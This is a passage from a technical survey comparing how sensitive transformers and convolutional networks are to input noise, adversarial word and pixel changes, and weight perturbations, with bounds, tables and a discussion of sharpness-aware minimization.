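The more bits a parity contains, the more its weight adds to this probability. PARITY puts all its weight on the largest parity, so no function is less stable. On 101 bits with $\rho=0.98$, PARITY's output changes with probability $\tfrac12(1-0.98^{101})\approx0.435$.

Vasudeva and colleagues bound the probability using the maximum sensitivity $S$, the largest number of single flips that change the output at any one input. They rely on a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019, by which a function with maximum sensitivity $S$ contains no parity of more than $S^2$ bits. Each factor $\rho^{|P|}$ is then at least $\rho^{S^2}$, and since the squared weights sum to one,

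$$\Pr[f(x)\ne f(y)]\le\tfrac12\big(1-\rho^{S^2}\big).$$

Average sensitivity gives a different bound. The probability that noise redraws at least one of $k$ bits is $1-\rho^k$, which is at most $k(1-\rho)$. Applying this to every parity and using the formula for average sensitivity gives

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne f(y)]\le\tfrac12(1-\rho)\,as_n(f).$$

This is O'Donnell's bound from the first section, because redrawing a bit with probability $1-\rho$ flips it with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. With $\rho=0.98$, noise flips 1% of the bits:

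| Function on 101 bits | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Bound from maximum | Bound from average | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MAJORITY | 51 | 8.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 | about 0.064 |
| PARITY | 101 | 101 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.435 |

The last value for MAJORITY is the limit for large $n$. The sums of the bits in the two strings then behave like two Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, which have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

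The bound from the maximum is useless for MAJORITY, because it can only help if $S^2$ is smaller than $n$, and here $S^2$ is 2,601. For comparison, two coin tosses disagree half the time, and even the output of PARITY changes only 43.5% of the time. The bound from the average is close to the true value for MAJORITY but exceeds 1 for PARITY.

A small change to the argument improves on both. Because $\rho^k$ is convex in $k$, the sum over parities is at least $\rho^{as_n(f)}$, so the probability is at most $\tfrac12(1-\rho^{as_n(f)})$. This gives 0.075 for MAJORITY and the exact value for PARITY. This bound is never weaker than the bound from the maximum, because average sensitivity never exceeds $S^2$.

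Vasudeva and colleagues combine their bound with their result on kernels and conclude that transformers have low sensitivity and are therefore more robust. The two results do not fit together well, because the kernel result concerns a preference for parities of few bits, which favours low average sensitivity but does not limit the maximum. For example, OR on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of practically zero and a maximum of 101. Vasudeva and colleagues also acknowledge that other architectures have a bias similar to the one they prove for transformers. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect transformers to be more robust than other networks, and the evidence that they are comes from experiments.

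### Random noise and chosen changes

Random noise is equally likely to flip any bit, so the average sensitivity over bits and strings determines how often it changes the output. An adversary can choose which bit to flip and needs only one that changes the output. Low average sensitivity therefore offers no protection against an adversary, and any guarantee has to come from the worst case. Only constant functions have a maximum sensitivity of zero, so every other function has some input on which flipping one chosen bit changes the output.

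Adversarial flips change the output much more often than random ones, even for a stable function such as MAJORITY. On 101-bit strings, flipping five random bits changes its output about 15% of the time. An adversary who flips five bits on the majority side changes the output whenever that side leads by nine bits or fewer, which holds for about 68% of strings.

The gap can be even larger with many real-valued inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a network's output is roughly linear near an image, a small change in a random direction typically moves the output about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or one fifty-fifth, as far as an equally long change in the worst direction. Token sensitivity averages over random noise, so it is more directly relevant to corruption robustness than to adversarial robustness.

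### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, consists of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage at five levels of severity. Vasudeva and colleagues used it to compare ViT-small and ViT-simple with the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They tested 14 kinds of damage:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
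| Blur | Gaussian, glass, motion and zoom blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost and fog |
| Digital | Changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation |

The ViTs were more accurate on almost all of the corruptions. Their advantage on noise is unsurprising, since they were already known to be less sensitive to noise in single patches. But they also did better on several weather and digital corruptions, which alter an image very differently. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of the whole image without adding pixel noise. The comparison used the second-mildest of five severity levels, and a repeat at the mildest level also favoured the ViT, so the evidence covers only fairly light damage.

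These four networks cannot show that sensitivity is the reason for the difference in robustness. Both ViTs had low sensitivity and both CNNs had high sensitivity, so any other difference between the architectures could explain the result equally well. The robustness comparison left out ConvMixer, which could have helped to separate these explanations because it works with patches but is as sensitive as ResNet-18.

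The training settings also differed. All four networks used stochastic gradient descent, but with these learning rates:

| Network | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| ViT-simple | 0.2 |
| ViT-small | 0.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.001 |

A larger learning rate limits curvature to a lower maximum, so training may have kept the ViTs out of sharp regions that the CNNs could reach. Learning rate alone does not explain the gap in sensitivity, since ConvMixer, trained at 0.06, ended up with almost the same sensitivity as ResNet-18, trained at 0.001. Different architectures also need different learning rates to train well, but these settings could still contribute to the difference in robustness.

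### Lowering sensitivity on purpose

To separate sensitivity from architecture, Vasudeva and colleagues trained further versions of ViT-small in two ways that lower its sensitivity:

- Noise augmentation adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to whole training images and keeps their labels.
- A consistency penalty compares the network's output on an image with its output on a copy in which one random patch has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The squared difference, multiplied by 0.25, goes into the loss.

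Both versions had lower sensitivity than the original ViT-small and were more accurate on a range of corruptions, above all noise and blur.

The architecture is the same in all three versions, so it cannot be the reason for this improvement. But the networks had also seen noise during training, and a network trained on noise should do better on noise whether or not low sensitivity helps in general. The two explanations are hard to pull apart because noise training and sensitivity reduction are nearly the same operation. For small noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and a network that already fits its data closely,

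$$\mathbb E\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2\approx\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $y$ is the training target and $\nabla f(x)$ is the slope of the output with respect to the input. Training on noisy images therefore penalizes steep slopes, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995. The consistency penalty does this one patch at a time. The formula is only a guide because the noise in these experiments was not small, but it shows why better accuracy on noisy images is not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

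Noise and blur both mainly affect fine detail, so blur isn't a fully separate test, even though neither method blurs the training images. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend on it less and loses less accuracy when blur removes it. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that training CNNs with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on fog and changes in contrast, which affect an image on a large scale.

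Weather and digital corruptions would therefore be the most informative, but the interventions helped least on them. This weakens the case that low sensitivity explains the ViTs' advantage over CNNs, because the ViTs also did better on several of these corruptions. The interventions may have helped little because these corruptions did only light damage, which left little room for improvement. The learning rate also changed, from 0.1 to 0.2 with augmentation and to 0.16 with the penalty, so the results do not isolate the effect of noise.

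A more direct test would apply the consistency penalty to ResNet-18 until it is no more sensitive than ViT-small. If lower sensitivity explains the ViTs' greater robustness, the gap in robustness should close, including on fog and snow. If the gap closes only on noise and blur, the ViTs' advantage on the other corruptions must have another source.

### Earlier and later comparisons of vision architectures

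The claim that vision transformers (ViTs) are unusually robust predates the work on their sensitivity. In 2021 Srinadh Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs trained on enough data were at least as robust as comparable ResNets to a broad range of perturbations. Sayak Paul and Pin-Yu Chen reported larger differences in 2022. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that CNNs tend to misclassify, a ViT reached 28.1% accuracy, more than four times that of a comparable CNN.

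These comparisons used the usual training recipe for each architecture at the time. Transformers were typically trained longer, with stronger data augmentation and newer optimizers, all of which can affect robustness. In 2021, Yutong Bai and colleagues compared a ViT and a ResNet of similar size using matched recipes. Training the ResNet with the ViT's recipe eliminated the ViT's advantage against adversarial changes. The ViT still did better on images from a different distribution than the training data, such as drawings of familiar objects, which Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention.

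Later CNNs put that conclusion in doubt as well. In 2022 Francesco Pinto and colleagues compared recent transformers with recent CNNs, notably ConvNeXt, and found that neither was clearly better. Zeyu Wang and colleagues then built CNNs without attention that were at least as robust as transformers. They cut the input into patches, enlarged the convolution kernels, and used fewer activation and normalization layers.

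Like the robustness gap, the gap in token sensitivity between transformers and CNNs shrinks with newer CNNs. It was much larger between ViT-small and ResNet-18, a design from 2015, than between ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt. This is compatible with a link between sensitivity and robustness, and it suggests that neither gap depends on attention alone.

### Adversarial changes to images

The early optimism about adversarial inputs has not lasted. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes ViTs as about as vulnerable as CNNs or even more so, citing earlier work that used stronger attacks. It notes that ViTs still rely on adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, and that their size and complexity make them especially likely to overfit during this training.

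Part of the early optimism about ViT robustness may have come from how researchers chose their attacks. Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial images rarely transfer between ViTs and CNNs, so an image altered to fool a CNN is a weak test of a ViT. The protection largely disappears when the attacker has the ViT's weights and can follow its gradients.

In *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), an ordinary small ViT classified 87.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 45.6% when an attack changed every pixel value by up to 8/255 in a single step along the gradient, and to 22.4% when it took two steps. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range and hard to see. The comparison includes no CNNs, so it doesn't show whether the ViT is more vulnerable than a CNN.

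ART also deliberately lowers sensitivity, but without adding noisy or attacked inputs to the training data. For each attention layer, Bouri and colleagues compute an upper bound on how strongly each output coordinate can respond to each input coordinate, and they add the sum of these bounds to the loss. Any improvement therefore cannot come from training on the kinds of corruption or attack used in the test. The bounds hold over a range of inputs, so the penalty acts on worst-case sensitivity, which is what matters against an adversary.

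With this penalty, the small ViT's accuracy rose to 51.2% under the one-step attack and 48.3% under the two-step attack, while clean accuracy fell by two points. These results call for caution because a two-step attack is weak. Gopal and colleagues use 20 steps and a standard battery of further attacks. On CIFAR-100, the ViT with the penalty was slightly more accurate under two steps than under one (26.3% against 25.5%). More steps should make an attack stronger, so the two-step attack may have been poorly tuned, or the penalty may have made the gradients harder to follow without making the network more robust.

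The penalty also reduced the summed bound in one layer from 833 to 0.04, but the effect on the whole network could be much smaller. Shrinking the attention outputs lowers the bound, but a later layer normalization can scale them back up.

### What one chosen word can do to attention

Vasudeva and colleagues measured the token sensitivity of text classifiers, but they tested robustness only on images. For text, theory gives some reason to expect trouble from chosen changes. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, study how far a layer's output can move when an attacker replaces one word's embedding. They define word sensitivity as

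$$\mathcal S(X)=\max_{i,\;\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt d}\frac{\|\varphi(X^{i}(\Delta))-\varphi(X)\|}{\|\varphi(X)\|},$$

where $\varphi$ is the layer and $X^{i}(\Delta)$ is the text $X$ after adding $\Delta$ to the embedding of word $i$. Every embedding has length $\sqrt d$, so the change can be as large as the word itself.

For a fully connected layer with random weights, word sensitivity is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ in a text of $n$ words. In a text of 100 words, one word accounts for 1% of the input's squared norm, so changing it moves the input by about a tenth of its norm, and the layer's output changes by a similar proportion. Word sensitivity still falls with text length when more layers are added.

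For an attention layer with random weights, word sensitivity does not shrink as the text gets longer. Bombari and Mondelli prove this in four steps:

1. Some direction in embedding space lines up with a constant fraction of the words in the text.
2. The random weights preserve this well enough that a changed word can get a high attention score from a constant fraction of positions. At least two very different changes achieve this.
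3. Softmax turns a high score into almost all the attention. If the changed word scores 10 and 199 others score 0, it gets 99% of the weight.
4. Many positions then output little more than a copy of the changed word. The two possible changes produce very different outputs, so at least one of them must be far from the original output.

This is consistent with the $1/n$ dilution from earlier sections, which holds for bounded attention scores, because here the attacker chooses an embedding that produces large scores. Replacing softmax with a ReLU weakened the effect, and word sensitivity then appeared to fall with text length.

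The theorem requires $d/\log^4 d$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension, to grow at least as fast as the length of the text. For BERT-Base, an encoder from 2018 with $d=768$, $\log^4 d$ is already about 1,950, so whether the theorem covers models of practical size depends on unspecified constants. Bombari and Mondelli therefore also tested the trained model. They gave it a text of about 200 tokens and changed the 42nd token so that it would attract attention. The vectors had changed greatly after the first layer, and the change grew in later layers.

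An attacker who can only use real words has fewer options, since the most damaging embedding may not correspond to any word. Bombari and Mondelli leave this case to future work.

They also regard high word sensitivity as a strength. Changing "positive" to "negative" in an instruction should change a language model's answer. In one of their tests, a model learns the label of a text through extra training and then has to give the opposite label to a copy with one changed word. If a model built on random fully connected features gave both texts nearly the same output before this training, it still does so afterward, and its squared error on the copy is close to 4, the error for answering +1 instead of −1. Models built on random attention features could reach an error near zero.

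Attention can thus have low average sensitivity but still react strongly to a few particular input changes. Average-case measurements could easily miss these reactions. Vasudeva and colleagues note that earlier experiments found similar word sensitivity in transformers and LSTMs, so the low token sensitivity they measured does not hold under every definition of sensitivity.

### Attacks on text classifiers

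Tests on trained models confirm that changing a few chosen words can be enough to flip a prediction. Bouri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). They ran three attacks on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a second language model, and TextBugger combines word swaps with misspellings. Each attack tries changes until the prediction flips or no options remain.

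| Condition | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, with penalty | QNLI, BERT | QNLI, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.1% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| TextFooler | 10.3% | 85.3% | 5.8% | 64.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 72.9% | 3.5% | 43.4% |
| TextBugger | 5.3% | 78.3% | 10.9% | 42.3% |

Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, which is consistent with low token sensitivity. RoBERTa's token sensitivity on QQP was 0.03, so a 30-token input has on average about one token where noise changes the prediction. Noise on one randomly chosen token would usually miss it, while an attack tries one token after another until it finds one that changes the prediction, and it can alter several.

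The attention penalty restored much of the accuracy and hardly changed accuracy without an attack on either dataset. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, at roughly 4.5 minutes per epoch on IMDB, while one of the stronger methods based on attacked examples took about 50 minutes. Because the training data contained no altered texts, this is better evidence that lowering sensitivity can itself improve robustness than the noise experiments on images are. However, the result concerns the worst-case sensitivity of attention, not the average sensitivity that transformers keep low without any penalty.

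The attacks also exaggerate how easily harmless changes mislead a model, because a different prediction may be correct when a replacement changes the meaning of a text. John Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that the replacements in two synonym attacks, including TextFooler, often altered the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. After they tightened the rules to preserve meaning and grammar, the attack success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

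In the original TextFooler experiments, published in 2020, Di Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier trained on IMDB reviews. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% for an LSTM, from 89.2% to 0% for a CNN, and from 90.9% to 13.6% for BERT. BERT held up somewhat better, but it had also been pretrained on a large body of other text. Yu-Lun Hsieh and colleagues likewise reported in 2019 that attention-based models resisted adversarial changes better than recurrent ones in sentiment analysis, textual entailment and translation. On text, transformers appear more robust than older architectures even to adversarial changes, but their advantage is small compared with the accuracy every model loses.

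### Typing errors, paraphrase and other changes to text

Most tests with typing errors also let an attacker choose them. In 2019, Danish Pruthi and colleagues changed one character in each film review, picking the edit that did the most harm. This lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, so a single wrong letter can replace one familiar token with several unrelated ones and shift the position of every token after them. Flipping one bit is therefore a poor model of a typing error.

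*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) tested classifiers on text that had not been altered to cause errors but came from a different source than their training data, such as reviews of another kind of product. BERT and RoBERTa lost much less accuracy than LSTMs, CNNs and word-counting models. The older models had not gone through comparable pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture. A change of source also affects topic and style throughout a text, whereas sensitivity measures the effect of small perturbations.

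In 2023, Kaijie Zhu and colleagues introduced PromptBench, which tests larger language models by perturbing the instructions in their prompts with misspellings, synonyms, irrelevant added sentences and rewordings that imitate non-native speakers. All of these lowered performance, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. PromptBench compares transformers with one another, and most of its perturbations were found by searching for harmful changes. A much closer test of whether low average sensitivity makes language models more robust would compare a transformer with a recurrent model of equal size, trained on the same text, under random typing errors and paraphrases not selected to be harmful.

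## Low sensitivity and flatness in trained networks

Sensitivity measures the effect of changing a network's input, and sharpness measures the effect of changing its weights. In a linear model $f(x)=\theta^{\top}x$, every change of input has an equivalent change of weights. For example, if $\theta=(3,4)$ and $x=(1,2)$, adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output by 0.3, and so does adding $(0.06,\,0.12)$ to the weights. As Vasudeva and colleagues point out, an input change $\Delta x$ always has the same effect as the weight change

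$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta x}{\|x\|^2}\,x .$$

This weight change depends on $x$, so it matches the input change at only one input. At $x=(2,-1)$, adding 0.1 to the first input again raises the output by 0.3, but adding $(0.06,\,0.12)$ to the weights doesn't change the output.

### What flatness implies about sensitivity

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$ before anything nonlinear happens. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this to relate the two kinds of change. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $Wx$. By the chain rule,

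$$\nabla_W f=g\,x^{\top},\qquad \nabla_x f=W^{\top}g .$$

The first gradient has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. The second has length at most $\|W\|\,\|g\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Together these give

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\| .$$

To connect this to flatness, suppose the loss is half the mean squared error and the network fits every training example exactly. The curvature of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ has one part that comes from the slope of $f$ and another that is proportional to the error $f-y$, which is zero here. The total curvature, summed over all weight directions, then equals the average of $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$ over the training examples, where $\theta$ contains all the weights. Therefore

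$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\times\text{total curvature}.$$

Ma and Ying found that the first-layer norm of a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST rose from about 1.03 to 2.27 and then stayed there. With a norm of 2.27, inputs of length 10 and a total curvature of 100, the typical (root-mean-square) input gradient is at most 2.27. In this network and a convolutional one, they also found that input gradients correlated strongly with weight gradients across solutions reached with different learning rates and batch sizes.

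A flat minimum with moderate first-layer weights therefore has low sensitivity to tiny changes at the training inputs. Low sensitivity does not imply flatness, however. The function $f(x)=a\,w\,x$ with $a=100$ and $w=0$ is zero for every input, so it has no sensitivity, but changing $w$ by 0.01 changes the output by $x$. The bound also does not cover large input changes, such as flipping a bit or adding strong noise to an image patch.

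Ma and Ying extend the bound to inputs near the training examples, including adversarial ones, by assuming that the weight gradient does not grow much when the weights move slightly. For $n$ examples, $N$ weights, batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, the extended bound contains the factor

$$\Big(\frac{2nN}{B}\Big)^{1/(2k)}\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\eta}} ,$$

where $k$ is the order of stability that they assume for stochastic gradient descent near the minimum. With 50,000 examples, a million weights, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, this is about 1.4 million for $k=1$ and about 61 for $k=10$. The guarantee therefore says little about realistic networks unless training is stable in a much stronger sense than usual.

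Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use all the layers instead of only the first. For a network with one output, they prove

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2\le\frac{\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2}{T_1^2+\dots+T_l^2},\qquad T_i=\frac{\sqrt{1+\|h_i(x)\|^2}}{\|W_i\|\,\|h_i'(x)\|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the input to layer $i$ and $h_i'(x)$ is its derivative with respect to $x$. Each layer adds to the denominator, so if $T_i=3$ in all of ten layers, the denominator is 90 instead of the 9 that one layer gives.

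Dherin and colleagues found that penalizing the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights reduced the input gradient. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also reduced it in a ResNet-18, which reached zero training loss in every case. The penalty affects the path that training takes but doesn't directly penalize the curvature where training ends, because the gradient of the loss is zero at every exact minimum, sharp or flat. The experiments covered MLPs and ResNets, but not transformers.

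### The shared embedding in a transformer

Ma and Ying state that their setting includes transformers. But a transformer multiplies every token by the same embedding matrix, so the gradient with respect to this matrix is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_W f=\sum_t g_t\,x_t^{\top},\qquad \nabla_{x_t}f=W^{\top}g_t .$$

The gradient with respect to a weight shared across tokens is a sum of one term per token, and these terms can cancel. If the output is $w x_1-w x_2$ and both tokens equal 3, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $3-3=0$, but the derivatives with respect to the two tokens are still $w$ and $-w$. A minimum can therefore be flat in the embedding weights even though the output is sensitive to individual tokens.

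The inequality still holds if the tokens are linearly independent, with $\|x\|$ replaced by the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the tokens. The tokens are independent in a text with no repeated words, if each word has its own column in the embedding matrix. They are not independent in a bitstring of more than two bits, because there are only two different tokens, or in a CIFAR-10 image cut into 64 patches of 48 numbers each, because 64 vectors in 48 dimensions cannot be independent.

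Learned positional vectors avoid the problem. If a model adds a trainable vector $p_t$ to the embedding at position $t$, the gradient with respect to $p_t$ is exactly $g_t$, so nothing cancels and

$$\sum_t\|\nabla_{x_t}f\|^2\le\|W\|^2\sum_t\|\nabla_{p_t}f\|^2 .$$

Under squared loss, flatness with respect to the positional vectors is enough to limit such a model's input gradient. Hahn and Rofin's sharpness measure excludes these vectors, and models with fixed or rotary positions don't have them.

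### A direct test on a vision transformer

Vasudeva and colleagues tested the relation in the direction that the inequalities leave open, by lowering sensitivity and measuring flatness. They compared the ordinary ViT-small on CIFAR-10 with the version that they had trained with a penalty on sensitivity to noise in single patches. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured two kinds of sharpness on the training set:

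| Measure | Ordinary training | With sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Output sharpness (average absolute change in output) | 39.166 | 9.025 |
| Prediction sharpness (share of predictions that change) | 0.5346 | 0.3982 |

Output sharpness fell by 77% and prediction sharpness by 26%. The difference may come from the scale of the outputs. If all of a network's outputs shrink by a factor of four, its output sharpness does too, though its predictions stay the same. The penalty encourages smaller outputs because it applies to the squared difference between the outputs for the clean and the noisy image. Prediction sharpness is therefore the better evidence.

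The weight noise changed more than half of the ordinary network's predictions, so the test reflects the landscape at some distance from the minimum more than the curvature at the minimum. The difference could also come from the higher learning rate used with the penalty, because higher learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima.

The comparison covers one model and one intervention. It includes no convolutional network, so it cannot show that the less sensitive architecture also has flatter minima.

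### Sharp minima in vision transformers

*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) found the opposite in image classifiers trained on ImageNet with only basic data augmentation. The largest curvature of the loss was about four times as high for the transformer ViT-B/16 as for the convolutional ResNet-152, and higher still for MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with MLPs that mix information between patches.

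They then trained the same networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced to avoid sharp minima. Ordinary training minimizes the loss at the current weights $w$. SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon).$$

Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and $\rho=0.05$. The highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the minimum is 0.25 when the curvature $\lambda$ is 200 and 0.025 when it is 20, so SAM favours the flatter minimum even though both minima have zero loss.

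Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it. It computes the gradient at $w$, takes a step of length $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. Each training step therefore needs two gradients instead of one.

| Network | Largest curvature | Training loss | Training loss with weight noise | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
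|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-152 with SAM | 42.0 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| Mixer-B/16 with SAM | 22.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4% | 48.8% |

ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. SAM raised the ViT's accuracy on them by 9.9 points, a larger gain than on clean images. The ViT kept 62% of its clean accuracy under corruption without SAM and 71% with it, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole gain in robustness. The ResNet gained much less from SAM.

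Without SAM, the ViT was less robust than the ResNet, the reverse of what Vasudeva and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C. The two comparisons used different datasets, model sizes and training recipes. Chen and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, so it is unknown whether their sharp ViT was also more sensitive than their ResNet, or whether SAM reduced its sensitivity.

The optimizer may explain part of the ViT's sharpness. Chen and colleagues trained it with Adam, which can remain stable at much higher ordinary curvature than plain gradient descent, as discussed under the edge of stability. The attention softmax seems to reduce sharpness. When they removed it from the ViT, the largest curvature rose to 1,236 and accuracy fell to 70.5%.

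Results for language models are mixed. In 2022 Dara Bahri, Hossein Mobahi and Yi Tay reported that SAM improved the fine-tuning of T5 models, especially on small datasets. But in 2025 Sidak Pal Singh and colleagues found that SAM often made language models worse, even with twice the compute. It reduced sharpness mainly by changing the statistics of the models' raw output scores, rather than by making the functions smoother. A modified version that prevented this did better than both ordinary SAM and AdamW, including on models with over a billion weights.

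### How a network can be insensitive and sharp

The averaging that makes transformers insensitive to single tokens does not make them insensitive to their weights. Consider a network that multiplies the average of its $n$ tokens by a weight $w$:

$$f=w\cdot\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}.$$

A small change to one token changes the output by $w/n$ times that amount. But if every token equals 1, the output changes at rate 1 with $w$, however large $n$ is. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 patches, so with $w=1$ the output would be 196 times as sensitive to the weight as to any one patch. A change to a shared weight affects all the tokens at once, and their effects add up if they point the same way.

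This could help to explain why Chen and colleagues found the highest curvature in the ViT's first layer, which embeds every patch with the same weights.

Token sensitivity averages over random noise, while the largest curvature measures only the sharpest direction in weight space. The largest curvature can therefore be high because of a few very sharp directions, even if the network is flat in almost all others.

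### Why sharpness is hard to compare

A network can also become sharper without any change in its function, because layer normalization cancels any rescaling of the layer before it when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If that layer's weights and biases grow tenfold, the same absolute change to them has a tenth of the effect, so the curvature in these weights falls by a factor of 100. Dividing them by 10 instead raises the curvature by a factor of 100. The same insensitive function can therefore have almost any sharpness.

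Chen and colleagues attribute the lower curvature of networks trained with SAM partly to sparser activity in the first few layers, but they also found that the weights grew. Larger weights before a normalization layer could reduce curvature by themselves without making the function more robust, which makes the effect of SAM harder to interpret.

Rectified linear units allow a similar rescaling. Part of the loss surface's geometry therefore comes from how the weights represent the function, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

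This rescaling does not affect Ma and Ying's inequality between the two gradients, because it raises $\|W\|$ by the same factor that it lowers $\|\nabla_W f\|$. It does affect their bound on the total curvature, which also includes the later layers. They argue that ordinary training keeps adjacent layers balanced, so the extreme cases don't arise in practice.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the dependence on such symmetries by treating all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measuring curvature between these points. A similar bound on the input gradient then holds if the gradient between these points controls the gradient in the first layer. Miyagawa also proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a solution in this sense, the total curvature there is at most $2B/\eta$ for batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, or 400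 when $B = 20$ and $\eta = 0.1$. In a test on a ten-neuron network with 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied this bound.

Attention has many more symmetries. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to cancel the change. For a head with 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix has 4,096 free entries.

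Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studies the effect of adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class in a softmax classifier. All the class scores shift by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But a common estimate of flatness in the last layer includes the squared size of these weights, so the shift can make the estimate arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the estimate on average, compared with centring the weights around zero.

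### Confidence and cross-entropy loss

Sharpness also depends on the loss function. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which becomes flatter as they grow more confident. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class:

| Output in favour of the correct class | Probability of the correct class | Curvature |
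|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Multiplying an output of 2 by five therefore reduces this curvature by a factor of about 2,300 without changing the prediction. If the noise affected only the earlier layers, the same change would make Vasudeva and colleagues' output sharpness five times as large, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

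Confidence does not explain the high curvature that Chen and colleagues measured in the ViT. The ViT had a lower training loss than the ResNet, which suggests greater confidence and should have made it look flatter. SAM also lowered the ViT's curvature while raising its training loss.

Even a network that fits random labels can be almost perfectly flat under cross-entropy. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove this for a network with one real-valued input and $n$ equally spaced training points. For any choice of labels, some weights give every point the correct label with an output of size $\gamma$, while the largest curvature is at most a constant times

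$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

Ignoring the constant, this is about 0.00000003 for 100 points and outputs of size 30. If the labels alternate, the function's predicted label changes between every pair of neighbouring points, so the function is highly sensitive even though it is flat. This combination is impossible under squared error, because every network that fits noisy labels exactly in this setting must be sharp.

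This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's Theorem 6, which concerns changes in outputs between −1 and 1, not the curvature of cross-entropy. But it shows that a preference for flat cross-entropy minima need not be a preference for insensitive functions. Qiao and Wang also show that overfitting is limited if the weights stay small, and that flatness still makes the function smoother in the region where the network is uncertain.

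### Whether flatter transformers generalize better

Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for rescaling by making each weight's perturbation proportional to its size. In its worst-case form,

$$S_{\max}(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

With $\rho=0.002$, each weight can change by up to 0.2% of its value. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the allowed changes scale with them, so the result stays the same.

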